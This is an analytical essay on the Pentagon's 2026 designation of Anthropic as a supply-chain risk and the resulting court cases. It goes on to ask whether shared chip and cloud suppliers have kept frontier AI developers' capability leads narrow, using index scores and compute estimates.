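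On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth published his own order about an hour later. The same day, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

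### What the order would have stopped

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a large Pentagon cloud contract, and the military uses Nvidia's chips. The order, read literally, would have made each of Anthropic's main suppliers choose between Anthropic and the military.

| Supplier | What it would have had to stop |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Renting Anthropic its main training capacity, including Project Rainier, and selling Claude on its cloud |
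| Google | Renting Anthropic TPUs, of which it had promised up to a million, and selling Claude on its cloud |
| Microsoft | Providing $30 billion of Azure capacity and buying Claude for Copilot |
| Nvidia | Investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic and working with its engineers |

Nvidia could still have sold GPUs to cloud companies, but those with military contracts could not have rented them to Anthropic. Oracle and SpaceX, the obvious replacements, work for the military too. Anthropic would have been left with small cloud companies that had no military business and far too few chips.

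Obeying the order would also have cost the suppliers a lot of money. The shared cloud contract can bring its four holders at most $9 billion in total through 2028, while Anthropic had promised to spend more than three times that with Microsoft alone. But these companies also sell the government other products and services, and the government reviews their mergers and licenses their exports.

Hegseth did not say whether Google and Amazon would have to sell their shares in Anthropic. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. But Anthropic delivered Claude to the Pentagon through a contractor, and he had just told such contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

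The order also affected ordinary customers. The March court opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, gives the example of a company that uses Claude for its customer-service chatbot. That company could not have remained a defense contractor, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with its military work.

### From a boycott to a narrower ban

Hegseth's formal decision of March 3 covered much less than his post. Anthropic received two letters the next day. One was based on section 3252 of the military code, which lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems if an adversary might use that supplier to sabotage them. The other was based on section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to customers'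 use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic sued on March 9. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so the company had to bring one case before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and another before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In San Francisco, the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, but they would not agree to a court order blocking it and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Lin later explained that the post could still do harm because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the boycott by "quietly declining" to give new contracts to companies that ignored it. A contractor that lost a bid would not know why, just as a cloud company would not know why its Nvidia GPUs arrived late.

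On March 26 Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She found that the measures looked like punishment for Anthropic's public criticism and went far beyond the government's stated security concerns, which it could have addressed by no longer using Claude. The district court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

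Lin made her decision final on August 27. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through those who deal with it.

Lin also rejected the claim that Anthropic was likely to sabotage the military's systems. Undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon had installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down, or see what the military asked it. The government's lawyers had shifted to arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after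 the formal decision, to say they were "very close" to a contract.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the Pentagon's judgment. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the Pentagon would need a new model within months and that it might be totally different from the current one. Judge Karen Henderson saw no sign of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

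On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas's opinion accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). So the judges in the two cases disagreed about whether a supplier's openly stated limits can count as a security risk. But the appeals ruling did not revive the boycott. It concerned Claude in the Pentagon's own information systems, whether the department or its contractors put it there, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

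| Measure | Who had to obey | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies | Blocked |
| Hegseth's post | Every company that does business with the military | Blocked, and the government no longer defends its legality |
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon and contractors on its national security systems | Struck down |
| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon and contractors that supply its systems | In force |

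Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling too, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

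### Suppliers stayed, some customers wavered

Three of the four suppliers stated their position within three days of the formal decision. Google said the decision "does not preclude us from working with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Amazon said its cloud customers could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Microsoft's lawyers reached the same conclusion about its office software, GitHub and its AI platform, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

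Most of these statements were about selling Claude, not supplying Anthropic with chips. Google's covered the most, since projects outside defense would include renting TPUs to Anthropic. All three companies followed the formal decision and in effect ignored Hegseth's broader post, which he had not withdrawn.

In April, Google and Amazon increased their investments in Anthropic and the computing capacity they promised it. Amazon announced its deal twelve days after the D.C. Circuit left the second designation in force. Nvidia did not distance itself from Anthropic either. Huang told Patel that month that he regretted not funding labs like Anthropic sooner.

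The suppliers' continued business with Anthropic is only modest evidence that a government cannot make them drop a developer. Hegseth narrowed his demand within a week, and Lin blocked the boycott within a month, so no supplier had to give up military contracts to keep Anthropic as a customer. The suppliers also had billions of dollars to protect in revenue from Anthropic and shares in it. If a start-up bought little computing and had no famous investors, its cloud company might have obeyed much more quickly.

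Anthropic's customers and resellers were more nervous. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own court declarations, which the government did not dispute:

- More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt".
- A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense.
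- Law firms suggested that Pentagon contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic, and many contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude.

Trade associations representing government contractors told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

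Losing customers can also eventually leave a developer with less money for chips. Anthropic expected the measures, if they stood, to cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, a loss of $3 billion, for example, would leave it about $1.7 billion less to spend on them. But its revenue more than doubled between February and early April, which suggests that the measures did little to slow its growth.

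### Lawful ways to direct supply

Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott, but the government has stronger powers over chips than his post implied. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 and must periodically renew, lets the president put some orders ahead of others. A company that receives a "rated" order for national defense must generally accept it and, if it cannot deliver everything on time, fill it before ordinary orders. The company can also pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

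Such an order can unintentionally harm a buyer. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its treatment for thyroid eye disease, because its contract manufacturer had to use the production slots for Covid vaccines.

The same could happen with GPUs. Suppose Nvidia can deliver 10,000 a month, half to Lab A and half to Lab B. The Pentagon then places a rated order for 6,000, to go into a data centre that Lab A runs for the military. If Nvidia splits the remaining 4,000 equally, Lab B gets 2,000 that month instead of 5,000. Lab A also gets only 2,000 for its own use, but it gains experience running the other 6,000 and may be able to use them for commercial work later.

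The Act covers TSMC's plants in Arizona and Nvidia's allocation of finished chips, but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs. It is unclear whether the Act would have let Hegseth rewrite Anthropic's terms of use, as he threatened to do. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped that threat by the time it announced the ban.

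Export licenses give the government another way to favor one developer. American companies need a license to put advanced chips in data centres in some countries, including the Gulf states, and to sell them to China. Officials could approve one developer's overseas site and delay another's for months. The delayed developer could still get chips at home, but the wait could matter if it had run out of American sites with enough power.

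Under the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, a chip company seeking a license to export advanced chips to China and certain other countries would have had to certify that American customers had the first chance to buy them. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defense act that October, but Congress left it out of the final law in December. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying the company never deprives American customers to serve anyone else. The bill treated all American buyers alike, so it could have helped American developers as a group. In a shortage, though, the buyers able to take the extra chips would mostly have been the large cloud companies.

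In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American officials consider going much further by using the Defense Production Act to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to the leading developer, the fictional OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from a fifth to about half. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the real law is poorly suited to that plan. The government could try to use rated orders to make the trailing companies rent their capacity to the leader, but it would probably need a new law to take the buildings and chips.

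## Whether shared inputs kept the leads narrow

Every American frontier developer has been able to keep buying from the main suppliers, and Hegseth's order did not change that. Judging whether this shared access has kept their leads narrow requires knowing how far apart their models are and how unequal their purchases have been.

### How close the leaders are

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure of the gaps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out its method, which resembles CAISI's exam, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted it to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests, using each model's average score on each test because results for single questions are often unavailable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026. At that rate,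 one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

| Developer | Best model by mid-August 2026 | Score, with 90% range | Time since another model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162 (159–166) | None, it set the record |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 (159–165) | None, it held the record before Fable 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157 (155–160) | 5 months |
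| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156 (154–158) | 6 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155 (153–158) | 6 months |

The range for Fable 5 covers more than six points, or over five months of progress, so the scores don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead. Google's entry belongs to its smaller, cheaper Flash line, so Google's real gap may be shorter. A single score also leaves out differences between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, while the reverse was true of Gemini models.

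GPT-4 led the index for eleven and a half months, the longest run of any model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Since then no developer has held the record for much more than seven months at a stretch. But OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records between September 2024 and June 2026, so leads have been short but have not passed between developers very often.

Users' preferences show the same narrowing. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year. With scores near 1,400, a 5.4% gap is about 75 points, which means users prefer the first model to the tenth about 60% of the time.

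All these figures describe released models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, so the gap between any two developers could be wider or narrower than the gap in their scores. Progress has also sped up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is almost 12 points more than Fable 5 scored about five months earlier, which is twice the usual pace. At that pace, a follower closes a ten-point gap in half the time, but the gap is just as significant while it lasts.

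### Computing power and rank

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each developer had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 155 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 153 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 150 |
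| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 133 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 147 |

Apart from Meta, developers with more computing power had better models. By August 2026 this pattern was less clear because Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. The estimates of Google's and Meta's computing power are especially uncertain because neither company says how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

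All five developers could buy the shared inputs, but not in equal amounts. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much computing power as xAI. Even so, the leads stayed at a few months, except in Meta's case.

### How Meta fell behind

Meta and Microsoft each received about the same number of H100s in 2023, more than any other company. By mid-2024 Meta had about 400,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI figures republished by Voronoi, a data graphics site. That was roughly twice as many as Anthropic or xAI had at the end of that year. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show, but Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2024 that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s.

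In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only about a month behind the best model on the index. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133 and was seven months behind. Meta then released nothing better for a year, and by early April 2026 it was almost nineteen months behind. Its next model, Muse Spark, cut the lag to less than five months.

Most of Llama 4's shortfall came from its lack of training in step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that models do much better on hard problems if developers train them to reason this way before answering. Ten days after Llama 4 came out, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that scored 14 points higher. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last large model without reasoning, had scored only 4.6 points more than Llama 4. So about two-thirds of Llama 4's gap with o3 came from reasoning, and the rest from its weaker base model.

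In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive to run a new lab. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It had plenty of chips both when it fell behind and when it recovered, so new people and methods probably explain the recovery better than chips do. But a company without those chips could hardly have closed a fourteen-month gap with one release.

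Nvidia presumably has no trouble getting its own chips, yet its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143 in June 2026, almost 19 points below the record. Nvidia may not be trying very hard to lead, since it makes its money by selling chips to the companies competing for the lead.

### Why Google did not run away

Google has had more AI chips than any other company, but that has not put it well ahead. It had 1.24 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024, nearly twice as many as Microsoft, according to Voronoi. By the end of 2025, its TPUs alone came to almost 4 million, by Epoch AI's estimate. Between September 2024 and June 2026, Google held the record on the index only twice, for 16 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro.

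One reason is that Google DeepMind gets only some of Google's chips. Epoch AI guessed in May 2026 that it used slightly under half of the company's computing power. The rest runs Google's other products or goes to cloud customers, including Anthropic. DeepMind therefore had about as much computing power as OpenAI, which owns almost no chips.

Google's case supports the shared-supplier explanation in one respect, because Google gave up some of the advantage it could have had by selling capacity to competitors. The size of that advantage depends on how much extra computing power helps a developer.

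### What extra computing power is worth in months

Ho and colleagues describe a model's ability as

C = s × ln(F) + b

where F is the number of training operations, s is how much ability rises with computing power, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated s from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods. On average s was 0.168. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

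e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

With that sixfold yearly gain, and a leader that has k times as much computing power as its follower, the formula used for China's lag becomes

months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln 6

Ho and colleagues' estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, mainly because s differed so much between the Llama generations.

| Leader's advantage | If efficiency grows 3 times a year | 6 times | 50 times |
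|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.1 months |
| Triple | 12.0 months | 7.4 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 15.4 months | 7.1 months |

With no gain in efficiency, the follower would never catch up unless it got more chips.

The formula assumes that the follower's training runs stay the same size, but in practice the follower buys more chips too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If a follower's training runs also grow fourfold a year, ln 6 becomes ln 6 + ln 4, and double the computing power gives a lead of only 2.6 months.

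The next table compares these predictions with the gaps behind OpenAI at the end of 2025. It converts scores to months at 14 points a year and assumes each developer used the same share of its chips for training.

| Developer | OpenAI's advantage | Expected lag, follower's runs the same size | Expected lag, runs growing fourfold a year | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.1 times | 0.6 months | 0.4 months | 1.7 months |
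| Anthropic | 1.5 times | 2.6 months | 1.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.8 times | 3.7 months | 2.1 months | 18.9 months |
| xAI | 2.8 times | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 7.0 months |

Computing power could explain half or more of xAI's lag and perhaps half of Anthropic's, but very little of Meta's. The formula fits single training runs less well. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI used 7.6 times as many operations to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. By the formula, that should have given xAI a lead of over a year, but GPT-5 scored higher within a month of Grok 4's release.

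By the same arithmetic, a supplier that halved a developer's chips would put it roughly another three to five months behind, about as far as Google was behind the leaders in August 2026. If Google had given DeepMind all its computing power, DeepMind would have had slightly more than twice as much and might have gained about five months. That is an upper limit, because Google needed some of that power to run Search.

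These calculations also assume that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods do not. In an example with invented numbers, mixture of experts makes a small run only 1.1 times as efficient but a very large run 4 times as efficient. A developer with more chips would then gain more from the same method, and the follower would need longer than the formula predicts.

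However, the sixfold rate may be out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. If methods now improve as much in one year as they used to in two, efficiency grows 36-fold a year, and doubling computing power is equivalent to only 2.3 months of progress in methods.

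### Better algorithms, and the chips used to find them

Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that chips matter less for the final training run than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credited algorithms for much of the recent improvement, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

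OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, and most of the 2026 Claude models took less than five times as many, or under 10²⁶. If each chip worked as fast as Meta's did on Llama 3.1 405B, 200,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. All five developers had at least three times that many chips by the end of 2025. A shortage of chips for a final training run of that size therefore can't explain why one developer's model is better than another's.

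Kaplan and McCandlish have some reason to stress algorithms, since Anthropic had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

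speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Doubling a developer's research computing power then makes its algorithms improve 37% faster. If its rivals improve their efficiency sixfold in a year, the developer improves its own almost twelvefold. Its lead grows by another 4.4 months every year for as long as its discoveries stay secret. If rivals learn each discovery six months later, they can build on it, and the extra lead levels off at about two months. An advantage in chips can therefore compound, as Yudkowsky feared, but only if ideas do not spread.

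Anthropic's rise fits this account reasonably well. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending tripled each year. But Anthropic caught up with OpenAI before it had as many chips. It released Fable 5 in June 2026, five weeks after it announced the first SpaceX lease and before it had most of the capacity it ordered that spring.

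### Other reasons that rivals stay close

Reasoning models show how quickly ideas can spread among developers. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. By late February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had reasoning models that scored higher than o1-preview. DeepSeek did this with restricted chips, while Meta, which had far more chips, did not. Access to the same suppliers cannot explain that pattern. At least five other factors could help keep leads narrow, and each would leave different evidence.

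If researchers carry methods with them when they change employers, a developer should improve after hiring from a leader, even if its chip supply doesn't change. Meta's recovery and xAI's quick start with experienced researchers both fit this. But both companies were also buying chips, so neither case isolates the effect of hiring.

If published research keeps developers level, leads should widen as developers publish less. Developers have become very careful about what they publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks disclosure could shrink its lead. If leads stay narrow for another year or two despite such secrecy,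 publication was probably not the main thing keeping them narrow.

A developer can use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one, as American officials accused Moonshot of doing. This lets a follower catch up cheaply, but only once the better model is available. A developer that relied on distillation should therefore trail the leader and do worst on tasks the leader's model refuses or rarely performs. Distillation cannot easily explain how Anthropic and Google took the record from OpenAI.

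Anyone can download an open-weight model and build on it, which should help the weakest developers most. Since January 2026, these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. They limit how far a developer can fall behind but do little to slow the leader.

Several developers may reach the same idea independently because they work on the same problems with similar tools. Shared suppliers may contribute to this, since shared kernels push developers toward similar designs. Dated internal records would show whether a team started work on a method before a rival's release or before it hired anyone who knew about the method, but outsiders don't have those records.

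If common supply is the main reason leads stayed narrow, gaps should open when one developer gets chips late and close once the chips arrive. Chinese developers have lagged by an average of seven months, which suggests an effect of about that size at most. Differences in when American developers got their chips have been too small and too secret to test the idea.

Better data may come from the developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, so its figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. Anthropic's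 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer divides its computing power. If several developers reported loss on the same text, along with how much computing power they use for research, outsiders could check whether improvements follow new chips or a competitor's release.

The evidence suggests that shared suppliers have shortened leads by some months, and that the spread of methods has mattered at least as much. Meta's lag was much longer than any difference in chips would explain, and a rival with fewer chips caught up with OpenAI.

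### A close race with few entrants

Common suppliers may also make the field smaller, because the richest companies can buy the most chips and others may drop out. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's computing power, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The five frontier developers in the table used almost two-fifths of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the two or three largest developers will reach 15% to 20% each, compared with about 11% for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

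A start-up that spends $1 billion a year on chips could rent about 57,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, roughly a thirtieth of OpenAI's computing power. By the formula, it would trail OpenAI by 23 months, even if it knew all of OpenAI's methods and every supplier treated it fairly.

Mistral has fallen further behind even though Nvidia has invested in it. Its best model was five points below the record on Epoch AI's index in February 2024, and its newest was nineteen points below in April 2026. Thinking Machines, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, has done better. The model it released in July 2026 was about nine months behind, so a well-funded newcomer can still get fairly close.

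A market without common suppliers would probably have had even fewer competitors. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in August 2026, and both companies own very little of the hardware they use. If Nvidia, Google and the cloud companies had kept their chips for themselves, neither developer could have trained those models.
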